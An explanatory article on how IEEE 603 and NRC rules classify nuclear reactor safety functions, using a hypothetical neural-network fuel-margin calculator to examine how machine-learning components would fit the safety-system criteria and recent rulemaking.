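# IEEE 603 and the safety classification of digital and machine-learning functions in nuclear power plants

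## What a reactor's safety systems do, and what a learned component is

IEEE 603 is a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. According to IEEE's summary, it sets minimum requirements for the electrical power, instruments and controls in a nuclear plant's safety systems. These systems shut the reactor down and keep the fuel cool when something goes wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, makes the standard binding on American plants. Engineers have traditionally built safety systems from relays, analogue circuits and software whose rules people wrote. Machine learning produces software whose behaviour comes from examples, and it is not obvious how the standard applies to such software.

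The plants discussed here are mostly pressurized water reactors, the most common kind. Pumps push hot, high-pressure water past thousands of fuel rods, which are thin metal tubes that hold the uranium. The water carries heat from the rods to steam generators, where the heat boils a separate supply of water into steam that drives the turbine. If the pumps stop, the fuel keeps producing heat while less and less water flows past to remove it.

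### A loss of coolant flow, from sensor to cooldown

Designers have to show in advance that a plant can withstand a list of faults and accidents within set limits. Each entry on the list is a design basis event, and the loss of every coolant pump at once is one of them. For the *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, part of AREVA's application for approval of a large reactor design, engineers simulated this event from a starting power of 4,612 megawatts of heat. It is over quickly:

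| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Outside power fails and all four coolant pumps begin to slow |
| 1.4 | Low pump speed produces a shutdown signal |
| 1.8 | The control rods start to fall |
| 3.0 | The fuel's margin to overheating has shrunk by its largest amount |
| 4.4 | The turbine shuts down |

The pumps are heavy and keep spinning for a while, so the flow falls gradually. Reactor power stays nearly level until the rods drop, and this mismatch between power and flow reduces the margin. The engineers delayed the turbine shutdown because an earlier one would have raised the coolant pressure soon enough to make the result look better.

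The chapter on reactor trip (emergency shutdown) in the *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* describes the path from sensor to control rods. Each pump has one speed sensor. The protection system is the part of the safety systems that senses plant conditions and generates the signals for shutdown and emergency cooling. It has four divisions, which are separate, redundant sets of equipment that work in parallel. Each division reads the speed of one pump and compares it with a setpoint, 92 percent of normal speed in the simulation. If the speed is below the setpoint, the division sends a partial trigger, in effect a vote, to all four divisions. Any division that counts two votes orders a trip. The orders open switches in the power supply to the coils that hold up the control rods. The rods then fall into the core under their own weight and stop the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons.

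Why two votes out of four? If one vote were enough, one broken sensor could shut down a healthy plant. If the trip needed all four, one broken sensor could block it. Suppose each division independently fails to vote when it should, with probability *p*. The trip then fails only if three or more divisions fail together:

P(no trip) = 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴

With *p* at one in a hundred, that comes to about four in a million. A two-vote rule also produces fewer false trips than a one-vote rule. If each division casts a mistaken vote one time in a hundred, the two-vote rule gives a false trip about six times in ten thousand, and the one-vote rule about four times in a hundred. These figures are illustrative and assume that the divisions fail independently. A common-cause failure, in which one shared defect disables several divisions at once, invalidates the multiplication.

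AREVA's engineers assumed that one division was out of service for maintenance and that a second had failed, which was more pessimistic than the voting rule required. Both remaining divisions must then vote for a trip, and they might be monitoring the two pumps that take longest to run down. The simulated trip therefore occurs only after all four pumps have dropped below the setpoint, and the 1.4 seconds include that delay.

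After the chain reaction stops, radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat as it decays. In the EPR analysis, natural convection keeps the coolant circulating. Relief valves let steam out of the steam generators, and an emergency feedwater system tops up their water until the operators begin a normal cooldown. Emergency feedwater is an engineered safety feature, which is equipment that the protection system starts to cool the core or contain radioactivity. Dropping the rods and removing the remaining heat are both safety functions. Under the definition in the NRC's proposed rule, *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), a safety function is a process or condition essential to keeping the plant within its limits in a design basis event.

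Those limits depend on the event. For a complete loss of flow, the EPR's designers had to show that the fuel would not be damaged. If the rotor of one pump seizes, which they treated as a more serious accident, the trip comes too late to protect all of the fuel. They predicted that the cladding, the metal wall of the fuel rod, would fail in eight percent of the core. They accepted this because the core could still be cooled and radiation doses at the site boundary stayed within the legal criteria. Designers do not always classify events the same way. The *AP1000 Design Control Document*, for a competing Westinghouse reactor, classifies complete loss of flow as an infrequent fault, while AREVA classified it for the EPR as an event that an owner should expect during the plant's operation.

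### Protection and ordinary control

Most of a plant's automation has nothing to do with emergencies. Control systems hold the water levels in the steam generators steady, for example, and send steam around the turbine when demand for electricity suddenly drops. Westinghouse's *AP1000 Design Control Document* describes control as what is meant to keep the reactor away from its safety limits, and protection as what shuts the reactor down when it gets close to one.

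Control and protection systems often need the same measurements. In the older plants covered by the *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, an NRC training text, control systems take some of their readings from protection sensors through isolation amplifiers. The amplifiers pass signals only from the protection side to the control side, and a short circuit or stray voltage on the control side does not affect the protection side.

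Safety analysts also treat safety-related equipment differently from other equipment in their calculations. "Safety-related" is the NRC's legal class for equipment that a plant relies upon in design basis events. When AREVA's engineers simulated the failure of a single EPR pump, they included equipment outside this class only where it could make the outcome worse. They left out an automatic partial trip, which helps by reducing power early. They included the sprays that hold down coolant pressure, because lower pressure brings the fuel closer to overheating.

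### How engineers build conventional safety software

A pump-speed trip needs one reading and one comparison. The fuel's margin to overheating takes more work, because no instrument measures it.

Small bubbles form on a hot fuel rod, break away and carry heat off with them, a process called nucleate boiling. Above a certain rate of heat flow through the rod's surface, the critical heat flux, the bubbles merge into a film of steam. Steam insulates, and the rod's temperature climbs fast. Engineers call this departure from nucleate boiling (DNB), and they express the margin to it as a ratio:

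DNBR = critical heat flux ÷ actual heat flux at the same spot

The film forms when the ratio falls to 1. At a ratio of 2, the heat flux could double before the film formed, provided the coolant conditions did not change. Losing flow lowers the critical heat flux, so the ratio falls even if the reactor's power has not changed. The permitted minimum is above 1 to allow for errors in the calculation. For the AP1000, *Reactor Core SLs* (safety limits) requires at least a 95 percent probability, at 95 percent confidence, that the hottest rod avoids DNB.

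The EPR's protection computers calculate the ratio continuously from coolant temperature, pressure, pump speed and 72 neutron detectors inside the core. The detectors hang in twelve strings of six, and each string yields one value of the ratio. The design contains a rule for nearly everything that can happen to the detectors. One faulty detector invalidates its whole string, and the number of invalid strings determines which of six setpoints the computer uses. Normally the computer compares the second-lowest of the twelve values with the setpoint, but if a control rod has dropped by accident, it uses the lowest.

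People decided on each of those rules and wrote it down, and conventional safety software is built from such decisions. Engineers write the requirements, and programmers write the code and record which part of it implements each requirement. This record helps them find missing functions, where no code implements a requirement, and unnecessary code that no requirement calls for. Testers then use each requirement to choose inputs and determine the expected outputs. For example, they might mark a detector as faulty in two strings and check that the program selects the setpoint for two invalid strings.

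Functional requirements for a safety system can be written well before the system is built. The Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program, a US research programme, has drawn up vendor-neutral requirements for a digital protection system that could replace the old ones in boiling water reactors. *CEAC Func. Design Requirements* sets out functional requirements for the computers that check control rod positions in an older generation of plants.

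### What training does

Suppose a designer uses a neural network to calculate the margin. This hypothetical fuel-margin network takes readings of power, temperature, pressure and flow and estimates the lowest DNBR anywhere in the core. That value indicates how much more heat the worst-placed piece of fuel could give off before a film of steam formed on it.

The idea is plausible. *Empirical Models for Multidimensional Regression of Fission Systems* (2021) cites earlier work on a neural network that calculates DNBR during rapid changes in the plant. Research on learned models of critical heat flux continues, as in *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification* (2026).

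A neural network is a long formula. It multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple curve, and repeats this in layers. A small network with six inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output has 4,673 adjustable numbers. Before training, these numbers are arbitrary, so the output is meaningless.

To train it, developers collect examples of plant conditions, each paired with the correct margin. Most would have to come from simulation, since nobody takes a working reactor to the point of DNB to gather data. (For *Prediction of the evolution of the nuclear reactor core parameters* (2023), researchers likewise trained a network on the output of a core simulator.) The training program measures how wrong the network is, typically by the average squared error:

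L(θ) = (1/N) Σ (f_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

θ stands for all the adjustable numbers, xᵢ for the readings in example i, f_θ(xᵢ) for the network's estimate and yᵢ for the correct margin. The program calculates how L would change if each number moved slightly, moves every number a little in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this many thousands of times. Developers test the network on examples they kept out of training, because a network with thousands of adjustable numbers can fit the quirks of its training examples and do badly on new ones. No one writes a rule for what the network should do when, say, two pumps slow down and a third does not.

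A learned component is software whose behaviour developers fitted to data in this way. It is a frozen model if they fix its numbers before installing it, so that the numbers cannot change while it operates in the plant. Like an ordinary program, a frozen fuel-margin network returns the same estimate for the same readings every time it is run properly on the same computer.

Fitting formulas to data is not new in this field. *On the prediction of critical heat flux* (2019) notes that specialists have not reached general agreement on the mechanism that triggers DNB, and that conventional formulas for it rely heavily on experiments. But such a formula has a modest number of coefficients and a stated range of use, and an engineer can write all of it into a requirements document. An engineer could also list the network's 4,673 weights, but a reviewer could not tell from them whether the network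 computes what it should.

The gap matters most when conditions in the plant differ from those in the training data, which machine-learning researchers call distribution shift. *Predicting Critical Heat Flux with Uncertainty Quantification and Domain Generalization* (2024) tested two learned models on 2,458 measurements, 151 of which fell outside the region that the training data enclosed. The standard deviation of the errors grew from 9.1 percent inside the region to 11.4 percent outside it for one model, and from 9.8 to 16.5 percent for the other. The paper judged that both models held up well, which seems fair for points that were probably not far outside. The largest individual errors occurred inside the region, perhaps partly because it held about fifteen times as many test points, so a model can still make a poor estimate when its inputs resemble the training data.

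A plant could move much further from the network's training data than that. In AREVA's simulation of the seized pump, the flow in the affected loop reverses within two seconds. If the developers of the fuel-margin network had trained it only on pumps that coast down normally, its training data would include no reversed flow. The network would still return a number, perhaps a reassuring one, with nothing to show that it was a guess.

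### The same calculation in two classes

How much this matters to a regulator depends on what the plant does with the number. Some American plants already calculate the fuel margin twice, with conventional software. According to the NRC training manual *Core Operating Limit Supervisory System (COLSS)* (2008), the core protection calculators can trip the reactor and are safety-related. They have to be fast and dependable, so their designers bias them to underestimate the margin. COLSS is a program on the plant computer that tracks the margin in normal operation and alerts the operators when it gets too small. It is more accurate than the protection calculators because it can take more time and use better sensors that fail more often, but it is not safety-related because it starts no protective action in an accident.

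The fuel-margin network could do either job. If it could trip the reactor, it would have to meet the criteria for safety systems, which engineers developed around equipment with a written specification. The NRC's *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), a draft guide to IEEE 603, explains "predictable and repeatable" partly as meaning that a given set of inputs must always produce the same outputs. A frozen network can meet that requirement and still be wrong every time. To call an output wrong, a reviewer needs some account of what it should have been, which the written requirements supply for conventional software. A function's class depends on its role, whatever technique performs it, but the criteria for that class assume that someone specified the function's behaviour beforehand. Nobody has fully specified a trained network's behaviour,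 so the question is what, if anything, can replace that specification.

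## How the NRC's rule makes IEEE 603 binding

IEEE is a private professional association, and its standards have no legal force of their own. American plants have to meet IEEE 603 because the NRC requires it in 10 CFR 50.55a(h), part of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the agency's rules. The regulation lists specific editions of standards, and which of them a plant must meet depends mostly on the date of its construction permit. An owner who wanted to use the fuel-margin network in a reactor trip would first have to check that date.

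### From private standard to law

In a draft notice about the 2009 edition of IEEE 603, the NRC described how an IEEE standard is developed and considered for use in regulation. IEEE sets up a working group of people with different interests in the subject, often including NRC staff, to draft the text. A pool of reviewers then votes. At least 75 percent of the pool must respond, fewer than 30 percent may abstain, and at least 75 percent of the respondents must approve. Voters see any objections the drafters could not resolve and may change their votes. After IEEE publishes the standard, the NRC decides whether to put it into a regulation, use it as guidance, or do neither.

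The NRC makes IEEE 603 binding through incorporation by reference. It names the standard and the edition in its regulations, and the Office of the Federal Register, which publishes federal rules, approves the reference. The named text then binds plants as if the NRC had printed it in full. Readers can buy a copy from IEEE or make an appointment to read it at the NRC's library in Maryland. The approval covers only the named edition, so when IEEE revises the standard, the legal requirement stays the same until the NRC makes another rule.

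The NRC relies on a private standard partly because a 1995 statute requires federal agencies to use standards of this kind unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical.

IEEE 603 refers to other standards, but these do not become law along with it. In *Amendment to SECY-98-294*, a paper for the Commission that heads the NRC, Travers (1999) explained that this is because the regulation does not require anyone to use them and the Office of the Federal Register has not approved them. One of them is IEEE 7-4.3.2, which covers programmable digital devices and so addresses software much more directly than IEEE 603 does.

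The NRC can still endorse such a standard in a regulatory guide, which describes a method that the NRC accepts for meeting a rule. An applicant may use a different method without asking for an exemption, but must then persuade the NRC's reviewers that it meets the rule. Much of the NRC's detailed advice on safety software is guidance of this sort, so a developer who offered other evidence in place of detailed software requirements would in many places be departing only from guidance. This is legally easier than departing from the regulation, but convincing the reviewers might be just as hard.

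### Which plants must meet which edition

The table lists the duties under the NRC's 1999 rule and shows how the agency's December 2025 proposal would change them.

| Plant or application | Under the 1999 rule | Under the 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit before 1 January 1971 | Protection systems follow the plant's own licensing basis or IEEE 603-1991 | IEEE 603-2018 becomes a further option |
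| Construction permit after 1 January 1971 but before 13 May 1999 | Protection systems meet IEEE 279 or IEEE 603-1991 | IEEE 603-2018 becomes a further option |
| Application from 13 May 1999 until a new rule takes effect | Safety systems meet IEEE 603-1991 | Safety systems meet IEEE 603-1991 or IEEE 603-2018 |
| Application after a new rule takes effect | Not applicable | Safety systems meet IEEE 603-2018 |

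A plant's licensing basis is the set of requirements and commitments on which the NRC licensed it. IEEE 603 replaced IEEE 279 and covers safety systems as a whole. IEEE 279 covers only the protection system, from the sensors to the input terminals of the devices that act on its signals.

The 1999 rule has a separate provision for new plants built to a certified design, which is a standard reactor design that the NRC has already approved by rule. Their owners follow whichever IEEE standard the certification names. Travers explained that NRC staff added this provision late in the process because the earlier wording could have forced designs the staff had reviewed under older standards to meet IEEE 603-1991 as well.

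Existing plants keep their older standards because of the backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109. It allows the NRC to impose new requirements on these plants only after finding them justified under the rule's criteria. The NRC avoids having to make that finding by making a new edition optional for existing plants.

If the plant with the fuel-margin network received its construction permit in 1975, its owner could choose to have the new trip judged against IEEE 279, which dates from 1968 and 1971. That would not exempt the network from much, because according to Travers, the basic criteria for protection systems passed unchanged from IEEE 279 into IEEE 603-1991. The older standard has no specific guidance on replacing an analogue system with a digital one, and NRC staff expected owners to consult newer standards for that.

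A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.59, determines whether the owner needs the NRC's permission before making the change. It lets owners make some modifications without prior approval if they can show that the change stays within certain limits. The NRC's *Integrated Action Plan to Modernize Digital Instrumentation and Controls Regulatory Infrastructure* (2017) reported that several owners had improperly carried out or documented these evaluations of digital equipment, and that others were holding back from digital upgrades because they could not tell how the NRC would treat them. A neural network in the trip path would almost certainly need prior approval.

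### From IEEE 279 to IEEE 603

The NRC switched from IEEE 279 to IEEE 603 because IEEE had withdrawn IEEE 279, so the regulation cited an obsolete standard. The agency proposed the change in April 1998 and published the final rule, NRC's *Codes and Standards* (1999), a year later. By then IEEE had issued a 1998 edition of IEEE 603, so the rule made the previous edition binding.

The proposal drew 16 comment letters. Its first version would have applied IEEE 603-1991 to existing plants that made "system-level replacements" of their protection systems. Commenters objected that the term was unclear and that the requirement amounted to a backfit. NRC staff explained that they meant a complete replacement, from the sensors to the signals that start protective equipment. They then dropped the requirement and made the standard voluntary for existing plants, which it still is.

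The next attempt was more ambitious but failed. In an August 2015 paper, NRC staff asked the Commission for permission to publish a proposal to adopt the 2009 edition. That edition added material on common-cause failure and required safety systems to be independent of other systems in their digital communications as well as their wiring. The staff also wanted to add their own conditions on system integrity, independence, maintenance bypass and record keeping. The proposed rule would have applied to some changes to existing plants.

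An NRC staff member objected in a formal non-concurrence (a procedure employees use to record dissent) that the restrictive part of the rule did not fit existing digital technology or the way the agency already reviewed it.

On 25 February 2016 the Commission refused to let the staff publish the proposal and told them to draw up a broader plan for digital systems instead. The NRC's action plan lists the principles the Commission set: new requirements should specify performance rather than method, be neutral between technologies (though guidance could be tailored to a particular one), and be the same for operating and new reactors. That October the Commission approved a plan under which the staff would help shape the 2018 edition of IEEE 603 and skip the 2009 one.

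If the NRC follows the principle of technology neutrality, it will not set separate binding criteria for learned components such as neural networks. A neural network would have to meet the same requirements as a relay-based system, and any document written specifically for neural networks would be non-binding guidance.

### The proposal to adopt the 2018 edition

On 19 December 2025, the NRC published its proposal to adopt IEEE 603-2018. The proposal is more modest than the 2015 draft, because the new edition would be compulsory only for applications filed after the rule takes effect, and the staff's conditions, including those on independence, have been dropped. The rule would apply to all types of power reactor, not just water-cooled ones. Only the first sentence of a new clause on common-cause failure would be binding, and the NRC would treat the rest as guidance. The NRC would also extend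 an existing allowance for equipment of low safety significance to the new edition.

The proposed terms do not fit the Commission's 2016 principle that old and new reactors should meet the same requirements. A plant from the 1970s could keep IEEE 279, while a new one would have to meet IEEE 603-2018. The backfit rule makes this difference hard to avoid, though its practical effect may be small.

The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Analysis for Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) put the rule's quantified benefits at zero and its costs at about $163,000, nearly all of which would fall on the agency itself. The case for the rule therefore depends on benefits that the NRC did not quantify, such as letting applicants use current methods. Another claimed benefit is that owners would no longer have to file plant-by-plant requests to use the newer edition. Yet the same analysis found no substantive difference between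 the 1991 and 2018 editions, and concluded that a plant following the newer one already complies and needs no such request. These two claims are hard to reconcile. Most likely, the rule would mainly remove doubt about whether plants can use the newer edition, which has some value to a company about to spend heavily on a safety system.

In the analysis, the NRC also considered endorsing the 2018 edition only in a regulatory guide. This would have cost less, but the regulation would still have cited a standard 27 years older. The NRC dismissed deleting all IEEE standards from the regulations because it expected considerable costs and saw no clear benefit.

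The NRC issued DG-1251, a draft regulatory guide on how to meet the standard, along with the proposal. If the NRC adopts the draft, it will become the second revision of Regulatory Guide 1.153. A frozen network can satisfy the draft's explanation of "predictable and repeatable" behaviour. The NRC's reviewers would give weight to that explanation, but as guidance it would not bind an applicant as the text of IEEE 603 does.

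The comment period closed on 17 February 2026, and a listing of the NRC's docket shows three comments, compared with the 16 letters of 1998. Much of the discussion had probably taken place already, because NRC staff held public meetings on the 2018 edition in September 2023 and September 2024, and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, sent its recommendations in November 2023.

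The date for the final rule has slipped at least once. A December 2025 schedule from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that follows the NRC's rulemaking, listed 24 June 2026. By 1 September, the group's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which takes its dates from the NRC's website, listed 30 October.

As of early December 2026, there is no confirmation that the NRC published the rule on that date. Until there is, the middle column of the table is the safer guide to the law. The rule would take effect 30 days after publication, so if the NRC did publish it then, the right-hand column has applied since 29 November.

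### Alternatives and exemptions

An applicant who cannot or does not want to meet part of IEEE 603 can propose an alternative under 10 CFR 50.55a(z). The NRC may authorize the alternative if the applicant shows either that it provides an acceptable level of quality and safety or that compliance would cause hardship without a compensating gain in quality and safety. The applicant must obtain the authorization before using the alternative.

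This route is open to the fuel-margin network in principle, but it does not make the technical problem easier. If the developers could not satisfy a criterion because nobody had specified how the network should behave in every condition, they would have to show that their substitute, perhaps a very large programme of tests, was good enough. The hardship test seems a poor fit because the owner could install an existing conventional calculation of the fuel margin instead.

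An alternative under 50.55a(z) also does not waive other regulations. The General Design Criteria, in an appendix to Part 50 of the NRC's rules, set basic requirements for a reactor's design. Several of them overlap with IEEE 603, including those on the protection system's reliability, independence and separation from ordinary control systems. A designer who wants to depart from one must normally obtain an exemption, a separate request with its own legal tests.

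In July 2026 the NRC proposed to loosen both constraints. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, described the 553-page package as possibly the agency's most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. It would widen the use of alternatives under 50.55a(z) and allow deviations from the General Design Criteria without exemptions. Comments closed on 31 August, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance lists 26 February 2027 for the final rule. If the package survives in this form, a developer with an unusual safety system would face fewer separate legal hurdles but would still have to persuade the NRC on engineering grounds.

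Companies that sell control equipment internationally also object to the work of showing that their systems meet IEEE standards. Many design first to the standards of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which other countries use. Doane (2018), in *Annual Update Regarding the Integrated Strategy*, told the Commission that vendors had successfully shown that systems built to IEC standards could meet the IEEE ones, but that they doubted it was worth the effort. NRC staff were then considering replacing the requirement to meet IEEE 279 or IEEE 603 with a short set of safety principles and guidance listing acceptable standards, possibly including the IEC's. The 2025 proposal keeps the requirement to meet a named IEEE standard.

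### Reactors licensed under Part 53

Since 29 April 2026, applicants have also been able to seek a reactor licence under Part 53, a new set of regulations for commercial nuclear plants. They can use it in place of Part 50, the traditional route, or Part 52, which covers certified designs and combined licences to build and operate a plant. The NRC (2026) describes Part 53 as risk-informed, performance-based and open to any reactor technology.

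Applicants under Part 53 are not automatically required to meet IEEE 603. The paragraph that imposes the requirement on new plants, 50.55a(h)(3), applies to construction permits and operating licences under Part 50 and to designs and licences under Part 52. It does not mention Part 53, and the December 2025 proposal would not add it. The proposal's opening words refer to "nuclear power reactors of all types", but they describe kinds of reactor, and the sentences that impose the duty still list only Parts 50 and 52. The NRC wrote the proposal before it published the final text of Part 53, so the final IEEE 603 rule could differ from the proposal.

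On this reading, 50.55a(h) does not require a Part 53 applicant to meet any edition of IEEE 603. Any such obligation would have to come from Part 53's own design requirements or from a condition in the plant's licence. An applicant might well choose the standard anyway, because the NRC's reviewers have used it for decades. A developer whose design includes a machine-learning component has more reason to consider not using it, but would then have to propose and defend other criteria.

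## How a function is placed inside or outside the safety system

IEEE 603 applies only to safety systems, so an owner has to know whether the fuel-margin network belongs to one before working out what the standard requires of it. Plant designers decide this function by function, and the NRC reviews their decisions. The designers start from the accidents the plant has to withstand and work back to the equipment.

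### From a list of accidents to a class

The designers first list the design basis events. For large water-cooled reactors, they have traditionally taken these events from Chapter 15 of the Standard Review Plan, the manual NRC staff use to review applications. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a package of rule changes proposed in July 2026, acknowledges that this list can be a poor fit for newer designs, especially reactors not cooled by ordinary water. Designers of such reactors have to build more of the list themselves. The NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* gives guidance on identifying the initiating events (the first faults, such as a power cut that stops the pumps), tracing the sequences that could follow, and choosing the events to use in the application.

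The designers then simulate each event and note which equipment they rely on to keep the plant within its limits. For the complete loss of flow in the EPR, this equipment includes the pump-speed sensors, the protection computers, the switches that cut power to the rod coils, and the rods. Later in the event, it includes the steam relief valves and emergency feedwater.

For each item, they ask whether the plant relies on it, during or after the event, to assure at least one of three outcomes:

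1. The reactor coolant pressure boundary stays intact. This boundary consists of the vessel, pipes and other parts that hold the high-pressure coolant in.
2. The operators or automatic systems can shut the reactor down and keep it safely shut down.
3. The plant can prevent accidents that might expose people off the site to radiation doses comparable to the NRC's guideline values, or can limit the consequences of such accidents.

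A function belongs in the safety system if it is needed for any one of these outcomes. The pump-speed trip and the rods qualify under the second, which is shutting the reactor down and keeping it safely shut down. Emergency feedwater qualifies under the same outcome, since a reactor does not stay safely shut down if nothing removes its decay heat. Valves that seal the containment building qualify under the third, which is preventing or limiting the consequences of accidents that could expose people offsite to radiation.

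The guideline dose in the third part is 25 rem, or 0.25 sievert. Designers calculate the dose to a person at the edge of the exclusion area, the zone immediately around the plant, over any two-hour period. They also calculate it at the outer edge of the surrounding low-population zone, for as long as the radioactive cloud takes to pass. In both cases they assume a major release, generally from a substantial meltdown of the core. According to a footnote to the rule, 25 rem is a reference value for judging designs and not an acceptable dose for the public. The word "comparable" leaves some room for judgement about less serious accidents.

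Whatever passes the test is safety-related and needs stricter quality assurance, proof that it can work in accident conditions, and compliance with the applicable industry codes. If it is part of a power, instrument or control system, it must also meet the applicable IEEE standard.

In practice designers repeat these steps, because the class also affects the analysis. In the dose calculations, for example, the NRC allows them to count only safety-related features as reducing the consequences. A designer must therefore either class a filter as safety-related or show that the doses are acceptable without it. AREVA's engineers left the EPR's automatic partial trip out of their analysis, which made the calculated result worse but meant they did not have to build that function to the criteria for safety systems. Similarly, the owner of a fuel-margin network could leave the conventional trip in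 the analysis and use the network for something else.

### IEEE 603, 10 CFR 50.2 and Class 1E

IEEE 603 uses the three-part test to define a safety system, and the NRC uses nearly the same wording in 10 CFR 50.2 to define safety-related equipment. Class 1E is an older term with its own definition.

| Term | Source | What it covers | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety system | IEEE 603 | Whole systems, though the standard's criteria are for their power, instrument and control parts | The three-part test |
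| Safety-related | 10 CFR 50.2 | Structures, systems and components of every kind, including pipes and buildings | The three-part test, with references to the NRC's own dose rules |
| Class 1E | IEEE standards | Electrical equipment and systems | Essential to emergency shutdown, containment isolation, core cooling or heat removal, or otherwise essential to preventing a significant release |

IEEE 603 has criteria for the instruments that start an emergency feedwater pump and for the pump's electricity supply. It has no criteria for how to make the pipe that carries the water, even though the pipe is safety-related.

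The NRC linked the terms "safety-related" and "Class 1E" in 1983, when it issued 10 CFR 50.49, its rule on proving that electrical equipment can work in accident conditions. It said it interpreted safety-related equipment as "essentially" the Class 1E equipment of a 1974 IEEE standard, and it put the link in a footnote. The NRC now proposes to delete the footnote because a more recent standard, IEEE 308, makes the same connection. The deletion would not change the meaning of Class 1E.

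If the fuel-margin network could trip the reactor, the computer running it would be Class 1E, and its hardware and software would both have to meet the criteria.

The definition in 50.2 depends on the term "design basis event", which 50.2 does not define. The definition in 50.49 covers normal operation, including expected disturbances, along with design basis accidents, external events and natural phenomena, but only where designers must ensure the same three outcomes. Using this definition in 50.2 is circular, because the events define the equipment and the equipment's purpose defines the events. In practice, the list in Chapter 15 has avoided this circularity for conventional plants.

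### A line without grades

The three-part test determines only whether equipment is in the class, not how much worse off the plant would be without it. For example, one trip might be the only thing that prevents a fairly common fault from damaging the fuel, while another might matter only in a single rare accident and have a second trip as backup. If the analysis relies on both, both are Class 1E, and IEEE 603 has no lower grade for the less important one.

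Equipment outside the safety-related class can also matter a great deal. If an ordinary disturbance requires a reactor trip and the rods do not drop, the event is called an anticipated transient without scram. The NRC has one rule for this event and another for station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power. It added such requirements when risk studies and operating experience showed dangers that the original lists of design basis events had missed. According to the NRC, experience with both rules has shown that plants can deal with these events adequately without the full regulatory treatment that applies to design basis events. Some of the equipment needed after a failed trip can therefore be outside the safety-related class.

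Section 50.55a of the NRC's regulations calls for quality standards that match the importance of the safety function. But IEEE 603 does not rank functions, so regulators have had to add risk-based grades through other schemes.

A good argument for a line of this kind is that designers can draw it without knowing how likely each piece of equipment is to fail, which is especially hard to estimate for software. But it leaves no intermediate class in which a learned component could perform a minor safety function and build up a track record. If the analysis relies on the component for any of the three outcomes, the whole standard applies.

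### Sensing, acting and supplying power

IEEE 603 divides a safety system into sense and command features, execute features and power sources. Sense and command features extend from the measured quantity to the input terminals of the execute features. Execute features are the equipment that acts, such as switches, valves, pumps and control rods. The standard sets criteria for the whole safety system and further criteria for each part.

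In the EPR's response to a loss of flow, the speed sensors and the four voting divisions are sense and command features, while the switches in the rod power supply and the rods themselves are execute features. The rods drop if their coils lose power, but a motor-driven feedwater pump needs power to run, so its emergency power supply is also part of the safety system.

The protection system is part of the sense and command features, and a fuel-margin network that can trip the reactor would be too.

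The standard treats supporting equipment in two ways. Auxiliary supporting features provide something the safety system needs to work, such as cooling for its computers, and must meet all of the standard's criteria. Other auxiliary features, such as a data recorder wired into a protection cabinet, are not necessary for any safety function but count as part of the safety system because nothing isolates them from it. They need to meet only the criteria that keep them from degrading the safety system.

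Equipment can become part of the safety system by being connected to it, even if no safety analysis relies on that equipment. The NRC's *Criteria for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems*, an earlier draft of DG-1251, noted that the 2009 edition of IEEE 603 had added requirements for classifying such equipment. Designers can keep a recorder outside the safety system by putting an isolation device between it and the safety cabinet, but the isolation device is then part of the safety system.

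Digital links complicate isolation because bad data can cause trouble even where the wiring is electrically safe. In the current draft of DG-1251, the NRC calls for independence in data communications between systems of different safety classes and warns that hazards become harder to identify as systems grow more complex. NRC staff would accept a hardware device that passes data in only one direction as a way to prevent unauthorized access through such a link. Such a device could let a network outside the safety system receive protection data without being able to send anything back.

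### "Important to safety"

The NRC's General Design Criteria use another term, "important to safety", for equipment that provides reasonable assurance that a plant can operate without undue risk to the public. In the early 1980s a group of utilities argued that this term meant the same as "safety-related", which would have exempted equipment that did not meet the three-part test from any requirement written for equipment important to safety. The NRC rejected the argument in Generic Letter 84-01 of January 1984 and maintained that "important to safety" was the broader class.

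The text of 50.49 supports the NRC. Under that rule, electrical equipment important to safety includes three groups:

- safety-related equipment
- other equipment whose failure in accident conditions could stop safety-related equipment from doing its job
- certain instruments for monitoring the plant after an accident

10 CFR 50.49 lists other equipment after the safety-related group, which would be unnecessary if "safety-related" and "important to safety" meant the same thing. The rule concerns whether electrical equipment can withstand accident conditions, so its list does not settle how far "important to safety" extends elsewhere in the rules. No test as definite as the three-part test for "safety-related" defines where the broader class ends.

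The NRC's usage can blur the distinction between equipment important to safety and safety-related equipment. In DG-1251, the agency summarizes Part 50 as requiring designers to ensure that equipment important to safety remains functional in design basis events. Section 50.2 uses similar wording, but only for safety-related equipment.

If an owner keeps a learned component out of the safety system, the component would not have to meet IEEE 603 as a safety system. It could still fall in the broader class of components important to safety and have to meet other requirements for that reason.

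### The fuel-margin network in four roles

Suppose an owner could install the same frozen network, on the same type of computer, in any of four roles. The table assumes that the plant has a conventional protection system in the last three roles.

| Use of the network | Likely class | Reason | What could change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips the reactor when the margin is too small | Safety system, safety-related, Class 1E | The safety analysis relies on the trip to shut the reactor down | The analysis relies on other trips in every event |
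| Feeds a controller that adjusts power in normal operation | Outside the safety system | The conventional trip protects the fuel if the controller makes a mistake | The analysis relies on the controller during an event, or nothing isolates it from the protection system |
| Advises the operators | Outside the safety system | No required safety action depends on the advice | Operators need it for a manual action that the analysis relies on |
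| Checks protection sensors for drift | Usually outside; doubtful if it replaces calibration | The check does not have to run during an accident | The network can disable a sensor, or the owner uses its results to postpone calibration |

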